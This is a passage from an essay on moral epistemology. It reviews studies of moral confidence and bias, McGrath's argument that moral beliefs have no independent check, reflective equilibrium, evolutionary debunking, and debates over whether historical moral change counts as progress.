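| 79 online workers | 32 claims and short stories about genetic technology | 0.63 |
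| 33 German teenagers | 35 ethical claims about genetic technology | 0.60 in one group, 0.55 in the other |
| 16 members of the German public | 6 claims about genome editing | 0.75 |
| 27 people in a brain scanner | Actions shown in pictures | −0.28, with response time |
| 48 students | 18 claims about genetic technology | 0.59, then 0.55 after discussion |

The scanner study is the weakest of the five because the researchers did not ask participants how confident they were. They used response speed as a proxy, since people usually answer faster when they are surer, and found that more extreme judgments came faster. In the student study, confidence was about 14 percentage points higher for each step an answer was from the middle.

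The title makes this sound more alarming than it is. "Extreme" here means strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing, so it includes the view of anyone who strongly agrees that slavery is wrong, and such a person is right to be sure. Heinzelmann and Tran also point out that people with no opinion may tick the middle of the scale. If enough people do this, the correlation will appear even if nobody is overconfident. Alternatively, strong views may rest on stronger evidence, but the researchers had no data showing that they do, and their questions had no agreed answers to check the views against.

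They worry that if moderates sound less sure, extreme views will seem better supported than they are, because people tend to believe confident speakers. A person could make the same mistake about her own views if she takes the strength of her feeling as evidence that she is right.

Confidence in a moral choice seems to depend partly on how easily the choice fits what a person already values. In *Confidence in Moral Decision-Making*, 609 Americans in two studies chose between options that traded money for themselves against harm to themselves or to someone else. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each person valued each option. The larger the gap between the two values, the more confident people were that they had chosen well.

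If this holds for moral choices generally, how confident people feel would be a poor guide to whether their values have drifted. At nineteen, Alice might have found it obvious that she should give a tenth of her income. In her twenties, as her priorities shifted, she might have felt torn. By thirty, it could seem just as obvious that she shouldn't. Her doubts in between would have been a sign of the change, but losing them would not show that her new view was right.

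People can also believe their view is settled when it isn't. In the study of philosophers, 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect before taking part. The order of the cases affected their judgments at least as much as it affected those of the other philosophers.

### Confidence after discussion

Some philosophers think that talking to people who disagree should make someone less sure, at least when the others are as well informed as she is. Whether these philosophers are right is a question about how to check one's values, separate from whether such conversations tend to make people less sure.

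Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran (2021), in *Moral Discourse Boosts Confidence in Moral Judgments*, questioned German teenagers before and after a weekend workshop. Seventeen of them learned about genetic technology, discussed its ethics in small groups and drafted recommendations. Sixteen attended a workshop on project management instead. Average confidence, out of 100, changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
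|---|---|---|
| Ethical claims, genetics workshop | 71 | 80 |
| Ethical claims, project management workshop | 68 | 70 |
| Factual claims, genetics workshop | 51 | 74 |
| Factual claims, project management workshop | 50 | 50 |

Some of the increase may be reasonable, since the first group had spent two days studying the subject, and their factual beliefs improved compared with the other group's. But their confidence also rose from 43 to 69 on factual questions they got wrong, so the workshop seems to have made them feel more knowledgeable than they were.

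The study is too small to settle much. The teenagers chose their own workshops, and the statistical tests treated 514 pairs of answers from seventeen people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The workshop also combined lectures, reading and debate, so it is unclear which of them raised confidence.

The experiment with 48 students, one of five that Heinzelmann and Tran report, better isolates the effect of discussion. Each student rated 18 claims, discussed nine of them by anonymous chat with a series of partners, and then rated all 18 again. The students could see their partner's rating as well as their own. Confidence rose from 76 to 82 on the claims they had discussed, but only from 76 to 78 on the rest.

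This increase is modest and need not be a mistake. The averages include pairs who agreed as well as pairs who did not, and a student who learns that a stranger independently reached the same view has some reason to be more confident in it. Opinions on the discussed claims also moved closer together. But the result counts against relying on conversation to reveal which of one's moral views are shaky, since a person may become more confident after an argument merely because she has practised defending her side.

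### Biases that people approve of

People would disown the suspicious influences on moral judgment discussed so far. Hardly anyone thinks an act becomes worse because of a story they read before judging it. Other influences are harder to call mistakes because the people they affect approve of them.

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, studied beliefs about facts that people think it morally good to hold. In their first two studies, 347 Americans considered claims including that God exists, that people have free will and that animals feel emotions as humans do. When participants said that their evidence did not favour a claim, they still believed it 17 per cent of the time. This rose to 43 per cent for the fifth of claims that they thought it morally best to believe, and they generally felt justified in these beliefs.

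In another study, 1,070 people read about one of two real surveys of tipping in Houston restaurants in the 1990s. The surveys used very similar methods, but one found that white customers left larger tips than others, and the other found no difference. People who learned the first result rated the survey slightly lower than people who knew only its methods and aims (3.5 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale). Learning the second result did not affect ratings. People who read the first, unwelcome result were also more likely to say that their view of what was disrespectful had influenced them. Across the whole study, 74 per cent said that such views had influenced them by the right amount.

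Whether this is a fault depends on one's view of belief. Cusimano and Lombrozo call it bias because it has nothing to do with accuracy, but they take no position on whether people should avoid it. It may be reasonable to demand stronger evidence before believing something insulting about a group of people. For a similar reason, jurors demand stronger evidence before believing that someone is guilty.

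Still, the habit makes values harder to correct. People often change their moral views by learning facts, like the man who gave up meat after finding out how farm animals live. If their values also influence which facts they accept, they will reject some of the evidence that might have changed those values. And since people approve of this influence, pointing it out may not be enough to remove it.

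People were much less willing to believe things merely because the belief would be pleasant or useful. So if Alice came to think that most charities waste their money, she would probably deny that this had anything to do with wanting to keep hers. She might be more open about refusing to believe something bad about her family. People may therefore recognise a bias they can regard as loyalty or respect but miss one that merely suits them.

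### Conviction

People are least willing to reconsider the views they connect with their basic sense of right and wrong, which psychologists call moral convictions. Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, review evidence that people regard their moral convictions as objective truths that should hold for everyone, and that they are less willing to compromise on them or listen to the other side. The review concentrates on the harm this does, but the same firmness has also helped people stand up against injustice.

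Some of this research measures how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy in general. In a typical task, someone looks briefly at two patches of dots, says which has more, and rates how sure she is. Her score depends on whether she is surer when she is right than when she is wrong, not on how often she is right. People who do badly on this measure tend to be more dogmatic about politics, and when they hold a moral conviction, they are especially unlikely to be influenced by what most other people think.

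Some evidence also suggests that moral feeling interferes with calibration. When the topic was morally charged, people's confidence in their answers to factual questions about climate change tracked their accuracy less well than it usually did for them. People use confidence to decide when to look further, so someone who is confidently wrong will seldom look for a correction. In a study of French participants judging whether news headlines were true, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, yet people were more willing to pay for more information when they felt unsure.

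Decety and colleagues say the direction of causation is unknown. Strong convictions may make people worse at judging their own accuracy, people who judge it poorly may be more prone to strong convictions, or something else may cause both. All these studies rely on questions with known answers. They give some reason to expect poor calibration about moral questions too, but nobody has measured it.

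### Why consistency is not enough

A person with firm convictions may give the same moral judgments every time they are retested and still be wrong. An inquisitor could condemn the same heretics every week, regardless of the order in which he saw them or how his clerk worded the charges. If another man judged just as consistently that they should go free, at least one of the two would be wrong every time.

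Reliable judgment requires consistency only as long as nothing relevant has changed. Someone who keeps switching between incompatible answers in that case must often be wrong. But a judge who sticks to his verdict after learning that the main witness lied is less reliable than one who changes it, even though he is more consistent.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that a person's overall pattern of answers is fairly stable because passing influences on single answers tend to cancel out. Someone facing a hard decision could therefore learn more about what she thinks by considering it on several days, with the options described in different ways, and seeing which answer she keeps reaching.

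But averaging removes only the influences that vary. If her upbringing or her friends push every answer in the same direction, she will reach the same mistaken verdict each day and in every wording. Researchers discovered order effects by giving different people different orders, but they can't give her a different childhood to see how it would change her answers.

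## Can a person check whether their values are correct?

Someone who knows no meteorology can check a weather forecaster's record by counting wet days. Suppose the forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days. Her forecasts deserve some trust if it rained on about seventy of them, but not if it rained on thirty.

Suppose Alice wants to know whether her aunt gives good moral advice. The aunt has told a neighbour to report his brother to the police, and has told Alice to stop worrying about her pledge. To count how often her aunt was right, Alice would have to know what she and the neighbour should have done, in which case she would hardly need the advice.

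Alice lacks an independent check, a way to test moral judgments without relying on moral judgment. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that nobody has one, and that people therefore know much less about morality than they think.

### McGrath's argument

Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, sets out the argument in detail. With its assumptions about consensus and experts made explicit, it runs:

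1. If someone disagrees with you, and you have no reason independent of your disagreement to think the mistake is theirs and not yours, then you do not know that you are right.
2. On controversial moral questions, consensus cannot give you such a reason, because there is no consensus.
3. Experts cannot give you one either, because without an independent check nobody can tell who the moral experts are.
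4. You have no other reason of this kind.
5. So your beliefs about controversial moral questions are not knowledge.

McGrath supports premise 1 with an example. You think your train leaves at quarter past, and your friend thinks half past. If you know she read an old timetable, you can stay confident. But if you're both equally likely to have made the mistake, you don't know when the train leaves, even if you happen to be right.

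McGrath's argument applies to disputed moral questions such as abortion, the death penalty, eating meat and Alice's question of how much people owe to those in dire need. It does not cast doubt on beliefs that almost everyone shares, including moral ones and the belief that there is a world outside one's own mind. It also does not cast doubt on evolution, because the experts agree about it even though some of the public does not.

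McGrath grants that there may be moral experts but argues that nobody can identify them. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, similarly distinguishes having exceptional moral knowledge from being someone whose advice others have good reason to trust. The obvious candidates for moral expertise disagree with one another. Moral philosophers have examined the arguments for centuries without converging, and different traditions admire different sages. People even disagree about what good moral training would be. McGrath thinks that growing up among virtuous people who seldom argue about ethics might be as good as taking ethics courses.

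This may help explain why it seems odd to take moral conclusions on trust. It is sensible to believe a physicist about electrons, but someone who gives up meat only because a clever friend calls it wrong seems to have missed something. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, raised this as a difficulty for realists, who tend to think that morality, like other subjects, has facts to discover. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers the explanation that deferring to someone no more likely to be right than oneself is always suspicious, and that other people usually seem no more likely to be right about moral matters.

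Some philosophers deny premise 1. They think a person who has in fact reasoned well may keep her view when an equally capable person disagrees. Even if they are right, their view is little help to someone who wonders whether she is the one who has reasoned well.

Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that McGrath's standards would rule out too much. Some pastors hold that the earth is under 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils to make it look older. They and their followers also dispute that biologists are the experts on this. If a check has to be uncontroversial, then fossils don't count as one, and nobody knows that the earth is old. Cosker-Rowland replies that the biologists' theory is simpler because it explains the fossils without a supernatural being, and that nearly everyone, including many theologians, accepts that one should prefer the simpler of two otherwise equal theories.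 Simplicity seems much less likely to settle a dispute about abortion.

Decker and Groll's other example shows how an independent check can help settle a dispute. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant discussed a game in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Vos Savant said that switching was better, and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to say she was wrong. The controversy faded after about a thousand school experiments, in which pupils played the game and counted the wins. Decker and Groll think she knew the answer before the experiments, because her argument was good. But no experiment could confirm a moral argument in this way.

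### Reasons to think oneself better placed

Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argued that McGrath had not shown that people lack reasons to suspect their opponents of error, and that the claim is probably false. McGrath then conceded that abolitionists were an exception, since they had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral judgment. But she asked whether anyone could say the same about one side of a present-day controversy.

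*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) uses the disagreements over same-sex marriage and equality between men and women to look for disadvantages in moral judgement that nearly everybody would recognise, including the people who have them. It also tries to explain why those people have not noticed. One disadvantage is refusing to consider that one might be wrong, which prevents a person from correcting mistakes. Another is the habit of resisting new ideas because they are new. Most people admit that their own tradition once had to overcome such resistance, though they may not think of this when they meet a new idea. A third is ignorance of common errors in reasoning, such as noticing only the evidence that favours one's side. Sherman claims that most people who are free of these faults support equality, but not that most supporters of equality are free of them.

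Giving everyone's moral judgment equal weight would have strange results. Sherman would have to become confident that human cloning is wrong, because a large majority of Americans told Gallup in 2014 that it was. Propaganda would also be a better guide to morality than argument whenever it persuaded more people.

Sherman admits to having no hard evidence that opponents of equality have these faults more often, and only weak evidence of being free of comparable faults. People are bad at noticing their own biases, and Cusimano and Lombrozo found that they often approve of the ones they do notice. There is also no independent check on whether money distorts *moral* judgment. Sherman infers that it does from how it distorts other judgments.

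Even so, the approach is useful to someone who disagrees with her past self. At nineteen, Alice pledged a tenth of a salary she did not yet have, among friends who admired her for it. At thirty, she believes that one per cent is generous, which saves her a lot of money. She was not impartial at either age, but she had more to gain at thirty. Anyone would count that as a reason to look hard at her later arguments, though it doesn't show that ten per cent was right.

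### Whether the values fit together

A person can also test her values against each other. The usual method is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made central to moral and political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, she starts with considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, until her principles and judgments agree. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and her beliefs about subjects such as psychology and economics.

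Suppose Alice is certain that she should ruin an expensive coat to save a drowning child. She might explain this with the principle that people should prevent terrible harm when it takes only a small sacrifice. But the principle also seems to require her to give more than one per cent. She must reject the principle, find a relevant difference between a child in a pond and a child with malaria, or give more. Whichever she chooses, she has found a conflict she could easily have overlooked for years.

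Other people can help someone check their values even if nobody can identify who has the right ones. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) distinguishes strong moral experts, who reliably know which moral position is correct, from weak ones, who can reliably work out what a position implies. Alice has no good way to recognise a strong expert. But if a philosopher tells her that her principle commits her to giving more, she can follow the reasoning and see whether it does.

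A set of bad values can be perfectly consistent. McGrath imagines someone whose considered judgments include "We are morally required to occasionally kill randomly". This person could adjust all her other judgments to fit and end up in equilibrium. McGrath concludes that following the method is not enough to justify a moral belief, according to Phillips's (2020) review of her book *Moral Knowledge*.

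Phillips replies that reflective equilibrium is a standard for societies, not individuals. A lone person who favored random killing would have little success defending that view if she had to reason with everyone else. If a whole society starts with mistaken judgments, he thinks, that is bad luck, and its members may still be justified in their conclusions. This is a plausible account of when people are to blame for their beliefs. But he accepts that they could still be wrong, so coherence still isn't a test of whether values are correct.

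Coherence can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Alice might defend giving one per cent with the theory that charity makes people dependent, when she accepted that theory mainly because she did not want to give more. Her beliefs would fit together, but the theory would add no support for her choice. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, therefore wanted background theories to have some support apart from the judgments they help justify.

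In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight defends the method partly by arguing that there is no alternative, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. Any justification therefore has to appeal to human judgment somewhere. Anyone looking for a check independent of human judgment is trying to prove this argument wrong.

### How things turn out

One such attempt is to judge advisers by what happens to the people who follow their advice. Suppose many people act on an old woman's moral advice, and their lives then go noticeably better though nothing else important in them has changed. If this happens often enough, the best explanation may be that she knows what she is talking about. This test is similar to checking the forecaster's record, except that someone has to decide which lives went better.

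That decision involves a value judgment, but perhaps a very easy one. Almost everyone agrees that a family is better off if its members stop screaming at each other, and someone could recognise that improvement without being able to work out how to end the quarrel. When people agree about the aim and need help reaching it, results are a fairly good check.

The results of advice are a poor check where people disagree about the aim. If Alice follows her aunt's advice and forgets her pledge, she will probably feel better and have more money, but those results leave out the people who miss out on malaria nets. A slaveholder whose adviser told him to keep his slaves might also have prospered. Counting everyone the advice affects would still require someone to decide how much a stranger's life counts against Alice's comfort, which was the original question. Advice can also change the values by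 which people judge the result, as police work would change Aneri's.

In her later work, McGrath gives observation a larger role, arguing that experience can confirm or undermine moral beliefs in the same ways as other beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks it seriously wrong to put a parent in a care home, and then learns that the most conscientious person she knows has done it. She might reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. Phillips finds this persuasive but points out that the observation matters only because she assumes this person would not do something seriously wrong. That assumption is partly moral. An inquisitor who learned that his saintly teacher had burned heretics could use the same reasoning to become more confident about burning them.

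### Rating the source of a belief

In *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, Sinhababu proposes a way to check moral beliefs that is meant to need no moral assumptions. Researchers first sort beliefs by the psychological process that produces them, then estimate each process's truth ratio, the proportion of its beliefs that are true. They use that ratio as evidence about the moral beliefs the process produces. For example, if only a tenth of a process's beliefs are true, nobody should be confident in a moral belief that rests on that process alone.

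It is hard to estimate the truth ratio without already knowing which moral beliefs are true. Sinhababu's first method is to check how often the same process produces true beliefs about other subjects. Galileo's telescope gave accurate views of distant things on earth, so it was reasonable to trust it about Jupiter's moons, centuries before anyone could send a spacecraft to look. Wishful thinking has often produced false beliefs about sport, investments and love, so a man should also distrust it when it leads him to believe that doctors will one day revive his frozen head.

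Sinhababu applies this to large numbers. Many people, asked to place a million on a line from a thousand to a billion, put it about halfway along. It belongs about a thousandth of the way along. Their moral responses may have the same fault. When researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill, the median answers were:

| Birds saved | Median payment |
|---|---|
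| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

If the same faulty process causes both results, people should not trust their feeling that a disaster a hundred times larger is hardly any worse. But the bird result is not conclusive, because people may have offered what they usually give to a good cause without judging how much the deaths mattered. People can also know that a feeling is unreliable without knowing how much 200,000 birds matter.

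The second method is to look for contradictions. A process for forming beliefs that produces many contradictions must produce many errors, even if we can't tell which beliefs are false. People reversed some of their answers when they faced the same moral dilemmas a week later, which shows that some of those answers were wrong. Disagreement between people can reveal much more error. If a process leads half of humanity to one view and half to its opposite, its answers to that question are no more accurate than coin flips.

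The result depends on which beliefs researchers group together. Suppose people disagree about sexual morality because different things disgust them. The unreliable process might be disgust about sex, disgust in general or emotion as a whole. The wider the category, the more moral beliefs come into doubt. Sinhababu thinks psychologists can settle which category is right by finding out which processes share a causal structure, but they are far from doing so.

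Sinhababu illustrates how checking the reliability of moral beliefs might lead to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. People are very reliable about some features of their own experience, such as how bright a colour looks to them. Some philosophers think people learn that pleasure is good in the same way. If so, and if every other basic moral belief comes from emotional responses that contradict each other from person to person, then the evidence favours hedonism.

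A moral assumption seems most likely to slip in here. A man can tell by looking inward that his pleasure feels good. But his accuracy about colours is little evidence that he would judge correctly whether pleasure is worth promoting, including a bully's pleasure in his victim's fear. Sinhababu accepts that a process reliable in one area can fail in another. For example, people are good at detecting other human agents, but the same ability may lead them to see gods behind storms. So the route works best for finding values to distrust. Using it to establish a positive value depends on the disputed claim that the same process operates in both areas.

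### Where values come from

The broadest reason for doubt is that natural selection probably shaped many of people's values, such as caring for one's children and returning favours. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street used this to pose a dilemma for moral realists, who must explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth.

If realists say that natural selection has no relation to moral truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for selection to have given people the right values. If they say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and there is a simpler explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not it was true that they ought to care. Street concludes that realism is probably false.

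Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, restates the worry by comparing morality with eyesight. An ancestor who saw predators where they really were was more likely to escape them, so selection gives us a reason to trust our eyes. But selection seems to have favoured moral feelings because they helped small groups to cooperate, which they could do without being true. Koon argues that, if moral realism is true, this is evidence that our moral sense is unreliable unless some other ability can confirm its judgements. The last premise is that we have no such ability, which is close to McGrath's claim that there is no independent check. Together, the premises would undermine all moral beliefs, not only the controversial ones.

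Koon imagines aliens who refuse to enter certain forests to show that reasoning of this kind can be convincing. They believe that entering is wrong, though not dangerous, and find this too obvious to need explaining. Visiting scientists work out that the ground there was once radioactive, though the radioactivity is long gone. The radiation caused mutations, so evolution favoured aliens who felt they must stay away. It is hard to believe that the aliens could learn this and remain just as sure that entering is wrong.

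Realists have several replies. One, in the spirit of the philosopher G. E. Moore, is that we can be more certain that torturing someone for fun is wrong than of any premise in the argument against moral knowledge. Some realists accept that selection favoured values that helped people survive, whether or not those values were true, but add that survival is generally good. If so, selection would have pushed people towards roughly correct values without anyone having to detect moral truths. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation, because a third factor, survival, links the evolution of our values to the truth about them.

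Koon rejects both replies. They are uncomfortable because the aliens could give them too. An alien could insist that she is more certain that the forests are forbidden than of any theory about radiation. She could also say that staying out is good and that, luckily, evolution made her kind stay out. A defender of the third-factor reply can answer that every defence of a basic ability is circular, since nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them. This is a fair point, but checking the senses this way could have shown that they were unreliable, because sight and touch might have contradicted each other or predictions based on them might have gone wrong.

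A realist can also question how much evolution explains. Selection would plausibly make people favour their relatives, but it is harder to see why it would lead anyone to think that a stranger overseas matters just as much. Perhaps people reached that conclusion by reasoning, as they did in mathematics. But moral reasoning needs premises, and if those came from selection, even good reasoning might only extend their errors to new conclusions.

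Knowing how a moral response arises may tell us less than it seems to about whether the response is correct. In *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, Killoren (2010) considers the suggestion that emotional reactions can't be evidence of right and wrong because they don't make anything right or wrong. By that reasoning, a thermometer couldn't be evidence of the temperature, since it doesn't make the room warm. Horror at pushing a man off a bridge might likewise be a response to something that really is wrong. The difference between a thermometer and a moral reaction is that people can test the thermometer against other signs of heat.

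### What the results mean for realists and anti-realists

Koon's argument is meant to count against moral realism, not to persuade anyone that all moral beliefs are unjustified. Anti-realists avoid its conclusion because they don't think there are mind-independent moral truths that our evolved beliefs could fail to match. An anti-realist among the aliens could say that she now knows why she cares about the forests and still cares. Or the explanation might leave her with no wish to stay out of them.

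Anti-realists can still make mistakes if the standard is what a person would endorse on reflection. The same discovery about someone's values therefore means different things on the two views:

| What she discovers | If realism is true | If the standard is her own reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Her values are consistent | They could all be wrong together | She has met part of the standard, but further reflection might change them |
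| A well-informed person disagrees with her | At least one of them is mistaken | Neither need be, unless they began with the same values |
| The process behind one of her values often contradicts itself | The value is less likely to be correct | The value may be a passing reaction that she would not endorse |
| Evolution explains one of her values | It may be correct only by luck | It remains hers unless learning this changes her mind |

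A moral realist has more reason to worry about being wrong than an anti-realist does. If realism is true, a whole society could have consistent values, agree about them, reflect on them at length and still be badly wrong, with nothing to reveal the error. For an anti-realist, if a value would survive all the reflection she could do, there is no further standard it has to meet. But she can't do all that reflection, so she has to predict where it would lead. She makes that prediction using judgments that change with the order in which she reads two stories, and she may rely on feelings that have drifted so slowly that she takes them for her settled view.

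### What partial checks can establish

Together, these checks could give Alice good reason to think she is wrong about giving one per cent, but they couldn't prove that she is right. She can find out whether the charity does what she believes it does. She can ask whether she would accept her own excuse from someone richer, and whether she reaches the same conclusion just after reading about a famine. If she holds her view only when she avoids the facts or thinks about her own bills, a realist and an anti-realist can agree that something has gone wrong, even if they disagree about how much she should give.

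Passing the checks would be weaker evidence that her values are correct, because the same comfortable upbringing may have influenced all of them. Agreement is stronger evidence if some of the people who agree with her have different backgrounds and interests.

She may not need certainty to act. Killoren gives the example of a coin that lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time. Nobody should believe the next toss will be heads, but someone who has to bet should bet on heads. Similarly, a slight reason to think one moral view is more likely to be right can be enough to act on when the stakes on each side are similar, but it isn't enough to justify making the decision permanent. Sherman might vote to legalise physician-assisted suicide in Massachusetts, partly to see whether attitudes change once people are used to it, but would be much less sure about making it a right under the American constitution.

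## Has moral change in history been progress?

Slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal in every country. Almost everyone today calls this moral progress. But people judge past changes by their present values, so any series of changes that ended in those values would look like progress to them. If the defenders of slavery had prevailed everywhere, their descendants might now admire the generations that overcame their moral doubts about it.

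The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating moral progress* (2021) separates the question of what standards a change must meet to be moral progress from the question of whether any changes have met them. Anyone who uses their own values as the standard has largely answered the second question already.

Even aimless change would look like progress to people who judge the past by their own values. If a society's values moved one step left or right along a line in each generation, with equal probability, then after *n* generations they would typically be about √*n* steps from where they began. Values would typically have been about ten steps from today's a hundred generations ago, five steps away twenty-five generations ago, and two steps away four generations ago. A historian who took today's values as correct would see her ancestors slowly approaching the truth, and a historian in any other generation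 who took that generation's values as correct would see the same pattern.

Arguing that moral change has been progress requires either a pattern in the changes that aimless change would not produce or a standard for judging them that people with other values could accept.

### The spread of liberal values

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics*, finds such a pattern in the spread of liberal values. He defines these as the belief that people are moral equals, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless violence and coercion, not as any party's programme.

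Huemer cites estimates that between 10 and 30 per cent of people in early and small-scale societies were killed by other people. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. In 1804 the American vice president killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Over the past few centuries, most governments have abolished torture, women have gained the vote, and empires have lost nearly all their colonies.

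Huemer argues that moral change has not been random, because the changes on different issues fit together, have run in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. They also happened too fast for natural selection to explain them. For example, white Americans stopped openly defending segregation within a few decades. He concludes that people have gradually been discovering that liberal values are correct.

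Moral progress can happen without anyone seeing far beyond their own time. In each generation, some people are slightly less biased than the rest and push for a modest reform. Once it succeeds, the next reformers can start from there. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. People who had grown up with Locke's kind of toleration found it much easier to extend it to atheists.

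Huemer's evidence makes it hard to believe that the changes had no consistent direction. It is weaker evidence that they led towards the truth, because other causes can also move values steadily in one direction. Average body weight, for example, has risen for decades in nearly every country, but not because people are discovering the correct weight.

He has a reason for singling out liberal values. We would expect evolution and culture to make people favour their own family and group, so believing in human equality looks like overcoming a bias. But people can go against an evolved feeling without correcting a mistake. A sect that taught parents to care no more for their own children than for anyone else's would also be overcoming a bias of this kind, yet most liberals would think it was wrong.

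### Correcting particular errors

Other philosophers try to show that particular changes solved particular problems, which requires no assumption about where history is heading. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher thinks our ancestors invented morality to make up for their limited sympathy with one another. In his view, people make moral progress by overcoming problems with their present arrangements, rather than by discovering mind-independent truths. Doctors can similarly cure diseases without having defined perfect health.

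Kitcher's method starts with people's complaints about something that the accepted morality permits. He asks whether the change they want would win support in an ideal conversation. According to Kellogg's (2022) review of Kitcher's *Moral Progress*, such a conversation represents everyone affected, and the participants use the best information available and engage with one another's perspectives. Kitcher considers a change progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of such conversations. Because oppressed people sometimes accept the judgments of those around them, he also wants societies to review some of their practices when nobody is complaining.

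By Kitcher's test, a worldwide victory for slaveholders would not have been progress, however many of their descendants approved of it, because it would have left the slaves' complaint unanswered. A change therefore doesn't pass the test just because it happened. But the test is already fairly liberal, since it requires that everyone affected have a say. It gives liberals a reason to call abolition progress, but it would not persuade an aristocrat who thinks that peasants' opinions don't matter.

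One of Kitcher's commentators objects that much moral progress has come from oppressed people seizing power, not from conversation. Kellogg quotes a documentary about women's suffrage: "They didn't give us the vote. We took it." Women's suffrage can still be progress if women had to take it. But if the winners of a conflict usually determine what later generations believe, later agreement is poor evidence of who was right.

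Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, identify a kind of error that even an illiberal person could recognise. They begin with water fleas, some of which grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators. Buchanan and Powell think people likewise become hostile to outsiders when they grow up among signs of threat, such as disease or competition for scarce resources. Safer conditions make wider concern possible but not certain. They cite experiments in which one person proposes how to split some money with a stranger, who can refuse and leave both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets tended to propose much fairer splits.

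People can also see threats that aren't there, especially when someone powerful gains from spreading fear. Suppose villagers drive out a minority for poisoning wells that nobody poisoned. The villagers are wrong by their own standards, as were the people who tortured suspected witches. Cases where such persecution stopped are the safest examples of moral progress, because even someone who thinks that poisoners and witches deserve to die should agree that sparing the innocent was an improvement.

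Not every moral change is like this. A Roman who bought captives at a slave market may not have cared what happened to them, even if he didn't think they were dangerous. And sometimes outsiders really are a threat. Buchanan and Powell's theory helps explain when people become more inclusive, but someone can accept all of it and still think we owe much more to our own group.

### Drift without selection

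In 2010 Nesov criticised the economist Robin Hanson's relaxed view of changing values, but Hanson has since become alarmed about such changes. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that a kind of natural selection used to limit harmful cultural change. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. If one adopted harmful customs, it often died out through war, famine or disease, and its neighbours took its place.

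Hanson thinks this process has broken down. The peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, among elites, into a single world culture. Cultures hardly ever die now. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people make heroes of activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

Some of the resulting drift is random. *Abstraction Worsens Drift* adds that people copy abstract values less accurately than behaviour, because they have to infer the values from what others do. A boy can see how his father greets a guest, but he has to guess whether the point is kindness, status or good manners. Other drift has a direction. Hanson suggests that rich, safe people are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war, religion and childbearing. A steady trend towards liberal values is therefore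 not evidence against his view.

His clearest example is falling fertility. Some insular religious groups, such as the Amish, have been doubling in number about every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 300,000 would double fifteen times in three centuries and reach nearly 10 billion. That projection relies on the strong assumption that birth rates won't fall and children will stay in the group throughout that time.

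Hanson's argument is about which cultures will last, and a culture can last without being good. War favoured cultures that were good at fighting, and many societies grew rich on slavery. Hanson replies that anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs to have descendants. This should worry people who want liberal values to survive, but it doesn't show that those values are mistaken. It does remove one possible reassurance, because modern values have not been tested for centuries, as some older customs had been.

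### Wealth, imitation and interest

In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson replies to Huemer that one of the two main ways national values differ is closely related to wealth and covers many of the attitudes Huemer wants to explain. Richer countries are more liberal in this sense, and countries become more liberal as they get richer, with an unusual jump when they suddenly get much richer.

Huemer objects that rich people in the past, such as aristocrats, were not liberal at all. Hanson replies that living in a rich society can affect people differently from being rich oneself. For example, rich societies have much lower fertility than poor ones, even when rich people within a society have about as many children as everyone else.

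Wealth and values may influence each other. *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis of 49 countries in which Welzel found that wealth encourages values that favour individual freedom, and that those values encourage economic growth. Even if wealth always came first, it might have helped people to see the truth by paying for more schools, just as it pays for better telescopes. The wealth explanation undermines Huemer's only if wealth changes values for reasons unrelated to whether they are right, for example by making people less afraid.

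Huemer thinks it would be too great a coincidence if separate causes had turned people against slavery, torture and war at about the same time. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, answers that these changes were not independent. Slavery tended to be a racist practice, so the histories of opposition to slavery and to racism are connected, and movements for racial and sexual equality influenced each other through their appeals to rights. Countries also influenced one another. Their governments negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights together, after a war that had affected many of them.

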